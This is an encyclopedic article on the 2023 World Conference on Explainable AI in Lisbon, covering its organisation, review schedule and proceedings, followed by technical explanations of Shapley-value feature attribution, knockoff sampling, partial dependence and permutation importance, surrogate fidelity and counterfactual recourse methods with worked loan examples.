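# The first World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Lisbon, July 2023) and its proceedings

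## How the conference was organised and what it published

The first World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI 2023) met in Lisbon from 26 to 28 July 2023. It was unrelated to the company xAI. The organisers invited computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and people from industry to work on how a person can understand what an AI system does and why. Springer published 94 papers from the conference in October 2023.

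Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. It exists because many AI systems now learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A bank that once wrote down its rules for granting loans can train a model on past loans, and the result may be a neural network with millions of numerical parameters. Such a network is a black-box model, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output by inspecting it. A developer who wants an understandable system can build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, or keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the model is trained.

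The two forms of post-hoc explanation that matter most for the Lisbon papers are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in a prediction or in the model's performance. For a refused loan, the applicant's income might get a small positive score and the amount requested a large negative one. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, give the example of a refused applicant who learns that a request for a smaller sum would have succeeded. They compare this with the causal explanation that the applicant asked for a lot. Only the counterfactual identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant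 also cannot tell from a large negative score for "amount requested" how much less to ask for.

### Founder and aims

Luca Longo founded and chairs the conference, according to his profile on the website of NOVA IMS, a university school in Lisbon. In 2023 he worked at Technological University Dublin; he has since moved to University College Cork. He has doctorates in artificial intelligence and neuroscience, and much of his research concerns cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. That background probably contributed to the breadth of the conference, which from the start treated explanation as a matter of human understanding as well as algorithms.

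The organisers set out their aims in the final call for papers, the World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence's *xAI 2023*. They attributed the growing interest in XAI to the complexity of models that learn from data and to the legal requirements that parliaments had begun to impose. In a version of the announcement posted by a research group in Pisa, KDD Lab's *XAI 2023*, they also cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. They wrote that the field had begun with post-hoc methods and was expanding towards neuro-symbolic ones, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules and can produce models that need no separate explanation. They also saw the field shifting towards the structure of explanations and the people who receive them.

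The published papers support the second of these claims much better than the first. Part of one volume deals with human-centred explanation, and several papers report experiments with people. None of the 94 titles contains the word "neuro-symbolic". Some neuro-symbolic work may have gone to a separate event instead. APICe's *xAI 2023*, an entry on a University of Bologna research portal, records that the conference hosted worldNeSy 2023, and "NeSy" is the usual abbreviation for neuro-symbolic AI.

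The call also lists suggested topics under seven headings: technical methods, ethics, psychology, social questions, law and administration, safety and security, and applications. It emphasises technical methods, with 47 topics, compared with 24 for psychology and nine each for social, legal and security questions. The psychology topics include counterfactual explanations and faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes), both of which a computer scientist might have expected to find under technical methods.

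### Submission and review

Authors could submit three types of paper. A full article had 12 to 24 pages, including references, and had to report an original and substantial contribution. A short article had 8 to 12 pages and had to present a finished study on a smaller scale, not work in progress. An extended abstract had 4 to 8 pages and had to define a problem, present a solution and compare it with related work, but could omit future work and details of proofs that reviewers would find plausible. The minimum lengths of the two shorter types were originally slightly lower. *Call for Papers*, which Chatzimparmpas (2023) sent to a mailing list for data visualisation researchers on 27 January 2023, allowed short articles of as few as six pages and extended abstracts of as few as three.

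The organisers asked authors to describe their methods in enough detail for others to scrutinise and reproduce the work. They encouraged authors to share data and code but did not require it, because user data may be confidential. Anyone who reported research on human subjects had to name the ethical or regulatory review the study had undergone, or explain why there was none. The organisers could also reject a manuscript outright if it relied on unethical research practices or perpetuated harmful stereotypes.

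Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The organisers promised each paper at least three reviews by members of the scientific committee, who judged originality, technical soundness, significance, contribution to knowledge and clarity. Papers that were incomplete, off topic or clearly lacking evidence could be rejected without a full review. After acceptance, authors had to act on the reviewers' recommendations, and the organisers reserved the right to exclude a paper from the proceedings if its authors ignored them.

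In January the organisers set 20 April as the deadline for papers and 12 May as the date for notifying authors. By the final call they had moved the deadline to 25 April but kept the notification date, which cut the time for review from 22 days to 17. Authors then had one week, until 19 May, to revise and register. With three reports on each of the 220 submissions, reviewers had to write at least 660 reports in those 17 days, if the committee kept to the posted dates. Computer science conferences often work fast, and a quick review can still be good, but 17 days leaves little time to rerun an experiment or check a long derivation line by line. Acceptance at Lisbon is therefore modest evidence that a paper's claims are right, and readers have to judge those claims mainly by the paper's arguments and data.

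### Special tracks

Part of the programme came from special tracks, themed sessions with their own chairs and calls for papers. Researchers could propose a track until 8 February 2023, and the organisers promised to reply by 15 February. They did not publish criteria for choosing among the proposals. They accepted some tracks before the deadline, since the message Chatzimparmpas sent on 27 January already advertised one on "Visual representations & analytics for xAI" and linked to a web page of accepted tracks.

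The track "Interdisciplinary Perspectives on XAI" was one such session, chaired by Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth. Their announcement, which the International Society for Presence Research reposted as ISPR's *Call*, began with concerns about biased decisions, mistrust, safety and gaps in responsibility. Many people regard XAI as a central remedy for these problems. Baum and Speith wanted papers on what an explanation must achieve socially, psychologically, legally and ethically to remedy them. Their suggested topics included effective human oversight, decision support in critical systems, and which moral and epistemic goods people may expect from explaining AI. The track accepted the same three types of paper as the rest of the conference, with the same deadline.

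Both tracks are reflected in the proceedings. The first volume opens with a section titled "Interdisciplinary Perspectives, Approaches and Strategies for xAI", and Baum co-wrote its first paper, a case study of explanation requirements in smart production. The second volume opens with a section on "Surveys, Benchmarks, Visual Representations and Applications for xAI". Other section titles, most clearly "Actionable eXplainable AI, Semantics and Explainability, and Explanations for Advice-Giving Systems", seem to combine the names of several tracks, though the wording alone is not proof.

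Sections are also broader than the tracks with similar names, so their titles don't reliably show who submitted to which track. The interdisciplinary section, for example, has papers on law and human learning, but also a statistical paper on how to fill in missing features when computing Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added.

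### The Springer volumes

Springer published the main proceedings, edited by Longo, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in volumes 1901 to 1903 of its series Communications in Computer and Information Science. The January call had scheduled publication for August, but the third volume came out electronically on 20 October and in print a day later. Springer says the 94 papers came from 220 "qualified" submissions, an acceptance rate of 43%. It does not define "qualified", and if the figure leaves out manuscripts that failed an initial check, the acceptance rate for all submissions was lower.

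The table lists the nine topical sections, with the longest title shortened. The counts come from DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science, which lists the contents of each of the three parts of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separately.

| Volume | Topical section | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Part I (CCIS 1901) | Interdisciplinary Perspectives, Approaches and Strategies for xAI | 10 |
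| Part I | Model-Agnostic Explanations, Methods and Techniques for xAI, Causality and Explainable AI | 14 |
| Part I | Explainable AI in Finance, Cybersecurity, Health-Care and Biomedicine | 12 |
| Part II (CCIS 1902) | Surveys, Benchmarks, Visual Representations and Applications for xAI | 7 |
| Part II | xAI for Decision-Making and Human-AI Collaboration, and for Machine Learning on Graphs | 13 |
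| Part II | Actionable eXplainable AI, Semantics and Explainability, and Explanations for Advice-Giving Systems | 12 |
| Part III (CCIS 1903) | xAI for Time Series and Natural Language Processing | 9 |
| Part III | Human-Centered Explanations and xAI for Trustworthy and Responsible AI | 9 |
| Part III | Explainable and Interpretable AI with Argumentation, Representational Learning and Concept Extraction for xAI | 8 |

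The three parts hold 36, 32 and 26 papers. Springer's page for the second volume, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Part II, lists 33 papers, but DBLP lists 32. Only 32 is consistent with Springer's total of 94 for all three parts, so 33 is probably a cataloguing error.

The first volume, *Explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), Part I, has 692 pages according to a library record, and the other two have 664 and 540. The papers are long for a conference, at 11 to 28 pages each, and only five have 12 or fewer. Extended abstracts of 4 to 8 pages were also eligible, but no paper in the volumes is that short, so almost everything published is either a full article or a short one that was lengthened in revision. Longo co-authored four of the papers. Conference organisers often submit work to their own events, and double-blind review exists partly for such cases.

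The section titles are a poor guide to where papers on a subject appear. The eight papers with "counterfactual" in their titles are spread over six of the nine sections, from image classification in Part I to hateful tweets in Part III. Papers on feature attribution are similarly scattered. Papers on health care are more concentrated. At least seven of the 12 papers in the section on finance, cybersecurity and biomedicine are about medicine, including one on brain scans in Alzheimer's disease and one on chest X-rays in pneumonia.

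The deadline for papers came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and large language models barely feature in the programme. Only two titles mention them. One paper tests the use of ChatGPT to write explanations for people who label sponsored posts on social media, and the other proposes combining GPT models with formal decision models. Most of the remaining papers explain classifiers of images, tables, graphs, time series or short texts. The sections below discuss a selection of the 94 papers, on feature attribution, counterfactual explanations and the testing of explanations.

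Not all of the material is free to read. The bookseller Schweitzer lists two chapters in Part II of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as open access under a Creative Commons licence. One presents a method for finding spurious correlations in neural networks, and the other explains patterns of vaccination against swine flu.

### Late-breaking work, demonstrations and doctoral projects

The less finished work appeared in a separate volume, *xAI-2023 Late-breaking Work, Demos and Doctoral Consortium Joint Proceedings* (2023), also edited by Longo. It was published on 18 November 2023 as volume 3554 of CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series. In *Preface*, Longo (2023) counts 25 late-breaking papers, four demonstrations and 11 doctoral proposals, all scheduled for the second day of the conference. Review for this volume was single-blind, meaning the reviewers knew who the authors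 were.

The late-breaking papers reported early ideas, preliminary results, prototypes and newly started projects, and were presented as posters. Each of the four demonstrations had its own stand and had to use a system that its makers had built and tested. Luis Paulo Reis of the University of Porto and Sarah Jane Delany of Technological University Dublin chaired the doctoral consortium, where PhD students discussed their plans with senior researchers. Grégoire Montavon and Paolo Giudici gave the students tutorials on how to build a hypothesis, set objectives, and state the assumptions and limits of a project. Longo thanks them for this teaching in his preface, which covers only the second day's tracks and does not list keynote speakers.

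Anyone citing work from the Lisbon conference can use the publisher to judge how finished that work was. The Springer volumes contain completed studies that went through double-blind review, while papers in the CEUR volume may be plans or first results and were allowed more room for error.

### Later editions

The conference has since become annual. The second edition was held from 17 to 19 July 2024 at the Mediterranean Conference Centre in Valletta, with the University of Malta (2024) as a partner. Its programme now included generative AI alongside health care, fairness, computer vision and privacy, and its four volumes of proceedings contain 95 full papers from 204 submissions. The third was held in Istanbul from 9 to 11 July 2025, and Riccardo Guidotti, Ute Schmid and Longo edited the proceedings, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All five volumes are open access and contain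 96 papers from 224 submissions, according to the OAPEN library's record of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which wrongly lists the event as the second conference. The main proceedings have stayed almost the same size for three years, with an acceptance rate between 43% and 47%. The organisers chose Fortaleza, Brazil, for the fourth edition, from 1 to 3 July 2026. *4th World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by the German agricultural research institute ATB, lists the same seven topic headings as the Lisbon call. In the 2026 call circulated by the French research network GdR IASIS, decisions on papers were due on 22 February, more than four months before the conference, compared with eleven weeks in 2023. Springer was due to publish the 2026 papers in September or October.

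## What feature attribution scores measure

Shapley values are probably the most popular feature attributions. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In XAI the players are a model's features and the payoff is usually its prediction. Let $D$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in the subset $S$ are held at the values of the person in question. Feature $j$ then gets the score

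$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference on the right is what $j$ adds to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

Suppose a bank's model predicts the chance that an applicant will repay a loan from income (feature 1) and the amount requested (feature 2). The average prediction is $v(\varnothing)=0.5$. Fixing this applicant's income gives $v(\{1\})=0.7$, fixing only the amount gives $v(\{2\})=0.6$, and fixing both gives $v(\{1,2\})=0.9$, the model's actual prediction for this applicant. Income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is the average of the two, 0.25. The amount adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is 0.15. The scores sum to 0.4, the difference between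 this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

The difficulty is in numbers like $v(\{1\})$. The model needs two inputs to produce any output, so whoever computes $v(\{1\})$ has to supply amounts from somewhere. Formally,

$$v(S)=E_R\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ are the applicant's own values, and the left-out features $X_{\bar S}$ come from a reference distribution $R$. SHAP, the standard method for computing Shapley values for machine learning models, usually draws them independently of $x_S$. If the features are correlated, some of the resulting inputs are unrealistic. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, give the example of a person who is two metres tall and weighs four kilograms.

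A model has no training data on anyone similar to such a person, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, but that output still counts towards the score. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) had made this criticism of methods that shuffle feature values. Explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated.

An alternative is to draw the missing values from the conditional distribution, which here means using amounts requested by people with the same income. This keeps the inputs realistic but changes what the score means. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two are always equal in the data. Independent filling-in gives $x_2$ a score of zero, but with conditional filling-in, fixing $x_2$ also fixes $x_1$, so the two features get equal scores even though the model never uses $x_2$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*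 (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) raises the related objection that methods confined to realistic inputs depend too much on how the inputs are distributed. However, *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* warns that independent filling-in can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. If $x_2$ is gender and $x_1$ is a close stand-in for it, an auditor may well want gender to get a nonzero score, while a programmer looking for a bug probably wants it to get zero.

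### Filling in features with knockoffs

Conditional filling-in is also expensive. Each subset of features needs its own conditional distribution, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, get round this by generating all the replacement values in advance, as knockoffs. Knockoffs are synthetic versions $\tilde X$ of the features $X$ that meet two conditions:

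$$(X,\tilde X)_{\mathrm{swap}(S)}\overset{d}{=}(X,\tilde X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde X\perp Y\mid X$$

The condition on the left means that swapping any subset of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The condition on the right means that the knockoffs carry no information about the outcome $Y$ beyond what the real features carry. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select relevant variables while limiting false discoveries. The swapping condition is the useful one for Shapley values because it guarantees that a row that mixes real and knockoff values has the same distribution as a real row, whichever features are real, so one sampler works for every subset.

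The procedure first trains a knockoff sampler on the data and draws several knockoff rows for the person whose prediction needs explaining. For each subset $S$, the program keeps the person's real values for the features in $S$, takes the rest from a knockoff row, and runs the model. It does the same with feature $j$ added to $S$, weights the difference between the two outputs as in Shapley's formula, and sums over all subsets. The score is the average of these sums over the knockoff rows. The same substitution works for SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide up a model's performance over a whole dataset instead of a single prediction.

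Blesch and colleagues tested knockoffs on the German Credit data, with a model whose decisions about real applicants depended only on gender. Ordinary SHAP ranked the loan rate as a percentage of income as the most relevant feature. With ten knockoffs per applicant, SHAP showed the role of gender for most of the 99 test applicants. In a second experiment, they applied SAGE 500 times to simulated data with four equally correlated features. SAGE missed the most important feature at correlations of 0.5 or higher when values were filled in independently, but with knockoffs it detected the model's use of that feature at every correlation level. This experiment also appears in Blesch's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Generative Modeling with Mixed Tabular Data* (2024).

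These tests are good evidence that knockoffs keep the inputs realistic, but weaker evidence that the sizes of the scores are right, because the researchers mostly checked which features ranked highest and left a comparison with other conditional methods to future work.

Knockoffs may make the scores too small. Suppose $S$ contains only feature 1, so features 2 and 3 need replacement values. A proper conditional draw for feature 2 would use only the value of feature 1, but the knockoff for feature 2 also depends on the person's real values of features 2 and 3, which are supposed to be absent. The replacement values therefore vary too little, and Blesch and colleagues expect this to shrink the scores. In the extreme case, an exact copy of the data meets both conditions for a knockoff, and filling in with it would make every score zero. The researchers compare the effect to regularisation, which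 accepts some bias in return for less variance. That may be worthwhile when there is only time to evaluate a sample of the subsets. When exact conditional Shapley values are feasible to compute, they advise thinking carefully before using knockoffs instead.

Later work has not settled how to fill in missing features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) argues that knockoffs follow the distribution of the original variables only under conditions that most realistic cases do not meet. This criticism seems fair for estimated knockoffs. In the German Credit experiment, for instance, the sampler used penalised linear and logistic regressions, which can miss more complicated dependence between features.

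Practitioners often average SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that this is safe if they average over artificial rows in which every feature varies independently of the others. The result holds even if KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, gets the individual Shapley values wrong. Independent filling-in is therefore useful for showing that a model can do without a feature, even though the unrealistic combinations it creates distort explanations of individual predictions.

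*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) shows that features with no influence on a prediction can get higher SHAP scores than the features with the most influence. The paper traces this to the definition of SHAP scores, not to faults in the software, so a better sampler would not be enough to fix it.

### Learning about the world from a model

A doctor who fits a model to patient records usually wants to learn about the disease rather than about the model. Accurate Shapley values don't guarantee that they will. In *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) found that even highly accurate models are often poor guides to the real-world process that produced the data, especially when variables are noisy or related.

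Molnar and colleagues studied this step from model to world for two older methods. A partial dependence (PD) plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Permutation feature importance (PFI) measures how much worse the model predicts when someone replaces a feature's values with random draws. For a fitted model $\hat f$, a feature $S$ and the remaining features $C$,

$$PD(x)=E\bigl[\hat f(x,\tilde X_C)\bigr]$$

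$$PFI=E\bigl[L(Y,\hat f(\tilde X_S,X_C))\bigr]-E\bigl[L(Y,\hat f(X))\bigr]$$

where the tilde marks sampled values and $L$ is a loss such as the squared error.

Both formulas again require a choice between independent and conditional sampling. Blesch's thesis illustrates the difference with a random forest that predicted the prices of 4,463 round diamonds. Independent sampling gave high importance to length, width, depth and weight in carats, while conditional sampling gave it to weight, colour and clarity. A round diamond's dimensions determine its weight almost exactly, so they add almost no information once the weight is known. The better choice depends on whether the user wants to know which features are associated with the price or what each feature adds to the others.

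Molnar and colleagues' main idea is to treat PD and PFI as statistical estimates. Statisticians read a regression coefficient as an estimate of something real and attach a standard error to it, but a random forest has no comparable parameter. They therefore apply the PD and PFI formulas to the true function $f(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$, the average outcome among people with features $x$. Although $f$ is unknown in practice, its PD and PFI are definite quantities that the values computed from a fitted model can estimate. The function has no value for combinations of features that never occur, so when features are strongly correlated, its PD and PFI may be defined only under conditional sampling. Even then they generally describe association, so a PD curve that rises with age doesn't show that ageing causes the disease.

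Once there is a target, the error has parts. For partial dependence,

$$E_F\bigl[(PD_f(x)-PD_{\hat f}(x))^2\bigr]=\bigl(PD_f(x)-E_F[PD_{\hat f}(x)]\bigr)^2+V_F\bigl[PD_{\hat f}(x)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the distribution of models that the same learning algorithm would produce from different training samples. The squared term is bias, for example from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship. The last term is variance between the fitted models. Computing an average from a finite number of draws adds a further error, which the researchers call Monte Carlo error.

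If the learning algorithm is right on average, so is its partial dependence, because PD is just an average of predictions. Importance is less well behaved, since the predictions pass through a loss function first. Molnar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for squared error with conditional sampling. In that case the error of a single model is

$$PFI_f-PFI_{\hat f}=2E_{X_C}\bigl[V(f)-\mathrm{Cov}(f,\hat f)\bigr]$$

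with the variance and covariance taken over the feature of interest, given the others. A model that captures only half of a feature's effect will give it half the importance it should have.

To address the variance, the researchers refit the model about 15 times on resampled data, compute PD or PFI on the data left out each time, and average the results. The spread between the refits gives a confidence interval. Because the refits share data, they resemble each other more than models trained on fresh samples would, so the naive interval is too narrow. The researchers correct this by replacing the usual factor $1/m$ in the variance, for $m$ refits, with $1/m+n_2/n_1$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the training and test sets. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the data used for training, the corrected interval is about three times as wide.

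They checked the intervals in 10,000 simulated repetitions with linear and non-linear processes. When each refit used fresh data, the 95% intervals covered their target 94% or 95% of the time. When all refits shared one fixed dataset, the naive intervals had poor coverage. The table gives the coverage for a linear process with 1,000 data points and refits on bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement.

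| Model | PD, naive | PD, corrected | PFI, naive | PFI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 41% | 89% | 25% | 68% |
| Random forest | 38% | 87% | 42% | 90% |
| Decision tree | 57% | 96% | 42% | 90% |

The correction improves coverage greatly, but 68% is still far below 95%. Coverage in these simulations is also measured against the average over refitted models, not against the true data-generating process. With fresh data, a linear model fitted to the non-linear process also reached 95% coverage, even though it cannot reproduce that process. The intervals measure variance but do not measure bias, which is hard to test and which some techniques introduce deliberately to improve predictions. They also leave out the uncertainty of the conditional sampler, which is itself learned from data.

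Within those limits, the intervals are useful. Molnar and colleagues fitted a random forest to 918 records from a heart disease dataset and computed conditional importance. A single forest ranked cholesterol among the top features. Averaging over 15 refits moved sex and an exercise measurement from the electrocardiogram (ECG) ahead of it. Only two features, the type of chest pain and the slope of an ECG segment, had intervals that excluded zero. Below the top two, the single forest's ranking was mostly noise.

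### Surrogates that predict alike

Sometimes people explain a black box through a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate it. The usual test of a surrogate is fidelity, or how closely its predictions match the black box's. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, point out that two models can make the same prediction for completely different reasons. Their metric, ShapGAP, compares the SHAP scores of the two models on the same inputs. Cloudastra's *ShapGAP for Evaluating Faithful Surrogate Models in XAI*, a summary on a company blog, gives two versions. One is the average straight-line distance between the two lists of scores,

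$$\mathrm{ShapGAP}_{L2}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert S_{bb}(x_i)-S_{wb}(x_i)\rVert_2$$

where $S_{bb}$ and $S_{wb}$ are the scores for the black box and the surrogate. The other uses the cosine distance, which compares only the lists' directions.

In the loan example, the black box had scores of 0.25 for income and 0.15 for the amount. A surrogate with the scores reversed and the same average prediction would also predict 0.9, so its fidelity for this applicant would be perfect, but the straight-line distance between the two sets of scores would be about 0.14. Mariotti and colleagues found in health care and finance data that models with high accuracy could still have unfaithful explanations. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) traces comparisons of two models' top-ranked features back to 2019, so the general idea was not new.

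ShapGAP depends on how the Shapley values handle missing features. If a surrogate agrees with the original model on every realistic input, conditional Shapley values are identical for both, because $v(S)$ uses only realistic inputs. Filling in missing features independently can give the two models different scores, but any "different reasoning" ShapGAP then detects comes only from inputs that never occur. Actual surrogates match less closely, and for them ShapGAP can detect real differences that a count of matching decisions misses.

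*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) supports the warning about fidelity. It examines when open language models can stand in for closed ones, whose internals researchers cannot inspect. Across eleven models from four families, agreement in predictions substantially overstated agreement in behaviour, which the study measured by leaving out parts of the input one at a time. *Faithful to What?* (2025) identifies another problem with using surrogates to learn about the world. Linear surrogates could follow a neural network's output closely and still fail to reproduce its accuracy gains over a simpler model, because the part they missed was small in the overall fit.

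### Importance and influence

Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, argues that Shapley values don't measure importance in the ordinary sense. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, decision theorists call $w_i$ the importance of feature $i$. The Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=w_i\bigl(x_i-E[X_i]\bigr)$$

which Främling calls influence. His example is a student's average grade, in which each course counts in proportion to its credits. A course with many credits is important for every student. For a student whose grade in it happens to equal the group's average, though, its Shapley value is zero.

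His alternative is contextual importance. It varies one feature over its whole range, holds the others at the person's values, and divides the resulting range of outputs by the range the model can produce when all features vary:

$$CI_i(x)=\frac{y_{\max,i}(x)-y_{\min,i}(x)}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

A companion measure, contextual utility, shows where the person's current value falls between the worst and best outcomes for that feature. Together, the two measures suggest which features have the most room for improvement, which might matter more to a refused loan applicant than a comparison with the average.

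Främling tested the methods on $f(x)=0.4x_1+0.3x_2+0.2x_3+0.1x_4$ with every feature at its average of 0.5. Contextual importance returned the four weights exactly. The Shapley estimates were all close to zero, and their signs changed at random from run to run.

A Shapley user could reply that zero is correct here, because Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the average, and this prediction doesn't differ from it. The changing signs come from the software's sampling, and an exact calculation for four features needs only 16 subsets. Främling's results also show that Shapley values can recover importance. When he averaged their absolute values over 1,000 inputs and rescaled them to sum to one, he got 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. This took 39 times as long as contextual importance, and the results varied more.

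That reply works for the test function partly because all four features have the same spread. Averaged Shapley values depend on how much a feature typically varies among the people in the data, while contextual importance depends on its extremes. On census data used to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, capital gains received 30% of the total under contextual importance and 14% under Shapley values. For marital status, the figures were 10% and 23%. Främling finds the high Shapley figure for marital status hard to explain. It is probably high because marital status separates large groups with different predictions, whereas a large capital gain can change a prediction a great deal but few people have one. Contextual importance can also produce unrealistic inputs, because it moves a feature to its extremes without adjusting the others. Främling acknowledges this and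 leaves the cases where the model behaves unpredictably on such inputs to further research.

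## Counterfactual explanations and whether people can act on them

To find a counterfactual explanation for a refused loan applicant, a program solves an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the applicant's features, $h$ the model, with output 1 for approval, and $\delta$ a change to the features. The program looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\;c(x,\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x+\delta)=1$$

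where the cost $c$ measures the size of the change. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, use a softer version that turns the condition into a penalty. Their program minimises

$$\ell\bigl(h(x'),y'\bigr)+C\,\theta(x',x)$$

over candidate inputs $x'$. The first term grows as the model's output moves away from the desired output $y'$, the second grows with the distance from the original input, and $C$ sets the balance.

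Suppose a bank approves a loan if 2·income − debt ≥ 5. An applicant with income 3 and debt 2 scores 4, so the bank refuses. The applicant could qualify by raising income by 0.5 or by cutting debt by 1. Which change is smallest depends on the cost function. If $c$ adds up the absolute changes, the best advice is to raise income by 0.5. If $c$ is the straight-line distance, the best advice is to raise income by 0.4 and cut debt by 0.2, which is a shorter distance but requires two changes.

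Both answers assume that the applicant can change income without changing debt. Suppose the better-paid job requires a car bought on credit, so that each unit of extra income adds 0.5 of debt. An applicant who follows the advice and earns 0.5 more has an income of 3.5 and a debt of 2.25, which gives a score of 4.75, and the bank refuses again. Each extra unit of income now raises the score by only 1.5, so income has to rise by 0.67.

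### Causes and time

Algorithmic recourse is the study of actions a person could take to get a better decision from a model. Its causal branch replaces $x+\delta$ with the result of passing the change through a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes plus noise. In the loan example, one equation would be debt = 0.5·income + 0.5, where the last 0.5 is this applicant's noise term and stays fixed when income changes.

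Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that these equations don't account for time. In one of their examples, college education improves skills, and skills raise salary. Someone who wants a higher salary can go to college or take a training course. If college has a large enough effect on skills, a causal method will recommend college, even though it takes years. They suspect that causal methods are generally biased towards root nodes, the variables at the start of long causal chains, because changing one affects everything downstream.

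Their remedy is to add waiting time to the cost:

$$c(x,\delta,Y)=c_s(x,\delta)+\lambda\,c_t(S,Y)$$

Here $c_s$ is the size of the change, $c_t$ is the time until changes to the features in $S$ have had their effect on the outcome $Y$, and $\lambda$ sets how much waiting matters. In the simplest version, $c_t$ is the length of the slowest causal path. Suppose the bank notices a pay rise after one month and a change in debt after two, and the debt for the car takes ten months to build up. The slowest path from income then takes 12 months and the path from debt takes two. With $\lambda=0.05$ per month, the total is 0.67 + 0.60 = 1.27 for raising income and 1 + 0.10 = 1.10 for cutting debt, so the advice switches to cutting debt. An applicant with a deadline could instead ask for the smallest change that works in time.

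One slow but unimportant path can dominate this measure, so Beretta and Cinquini also propose an average over all paths $\pi$:

$$c_t(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_\pi w_\pi t_\pi}{\sum_\pi w_\pi}$$

where $t_\pi$ is the time a path takes and $w_\pi$ is the product of the causal coefficients along it. This version has a flaw when paths work in opposite directions. In the loan example, income has a direct path with weight 2 that takes one month, and a path through debt with weight −0.5 that takes 12. The average comes to −2.7 months. Using the absolute values of the weights would avoid negative waiting times.

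Beretta and Cinquini wrote a causal model of loan approval with eight features, inspired by the German Credit data, and drew 10,000 simulated applicants from it. They then raised each feature by the same cost and measured the effect on the average outcome. Education had an effect of 0.181 per unit of cost and income 0.137, so a method that ignores time would recommend education first, which is the bias they had predicted.

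However, the result depends on how they measured cost. Researchers usually divide a change by the feature's total standard deviation. Beretta and Cinquini divided by the standard deviation of the feature's own noise, leaving out variation inherited from its causes, because the usual method understates the cost of changing features late in the causal chain. With their equations, raising income by its total standard deviation adds about 389 to income, while raising education by its total standard deviation adds about 267. Education affects approval only through income in this model, so the usual cost would have favoured changing income. The simulation also contains no response times, so it gives a reason to add the time term but doesn't test it.

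The advice can also stop working if the model or the economy changes while the applicant is following it, a problem that *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) addresses.

### Plausible and feasible changes

*Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) calls a counterfactual plausible if it respects real-world constraints, such as that people can't get younger, and achievable if the person receiving it could make the changes it recommends. Many methods try to ensure plausibility by staying close to observed data. This makes it likely that someone could have the recommended features, but the person receiving the recommendation may not be able to acquire them.

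Höllig, Markus and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter test in *Semantic Meaningfulness*. They generate data from a known structural causal model, train a classifier on the data, and use a counterfactual method to explain the classifier. The causal model is the ground truth for two metrics. Semantic Meaningful Output (SMO) checks whether the outcome changes in the causal model as well as in the classifier. Semantic Meaningful Relations (SMR) is the fraction of causal relations that the counterfactual respects. If the bank's formula were also the true rule, the failed advice in the loan example (income 3.5, debt 2) would pass SMO, because anyone with those features qualifies. It would score lower on SMR, because the extra income should have brought extra debt.

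The benchmark has six datasets. Three are artificial, with three variables each, and three imitate data on nutrition, credit and economic growth, with seven to 11 variables each. The researchers trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network on each dataset, and tried to generate 250 counterfactuals for every workable combination of dataset, classifier and method. Höllig (2025) describes the benchmark at length in *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

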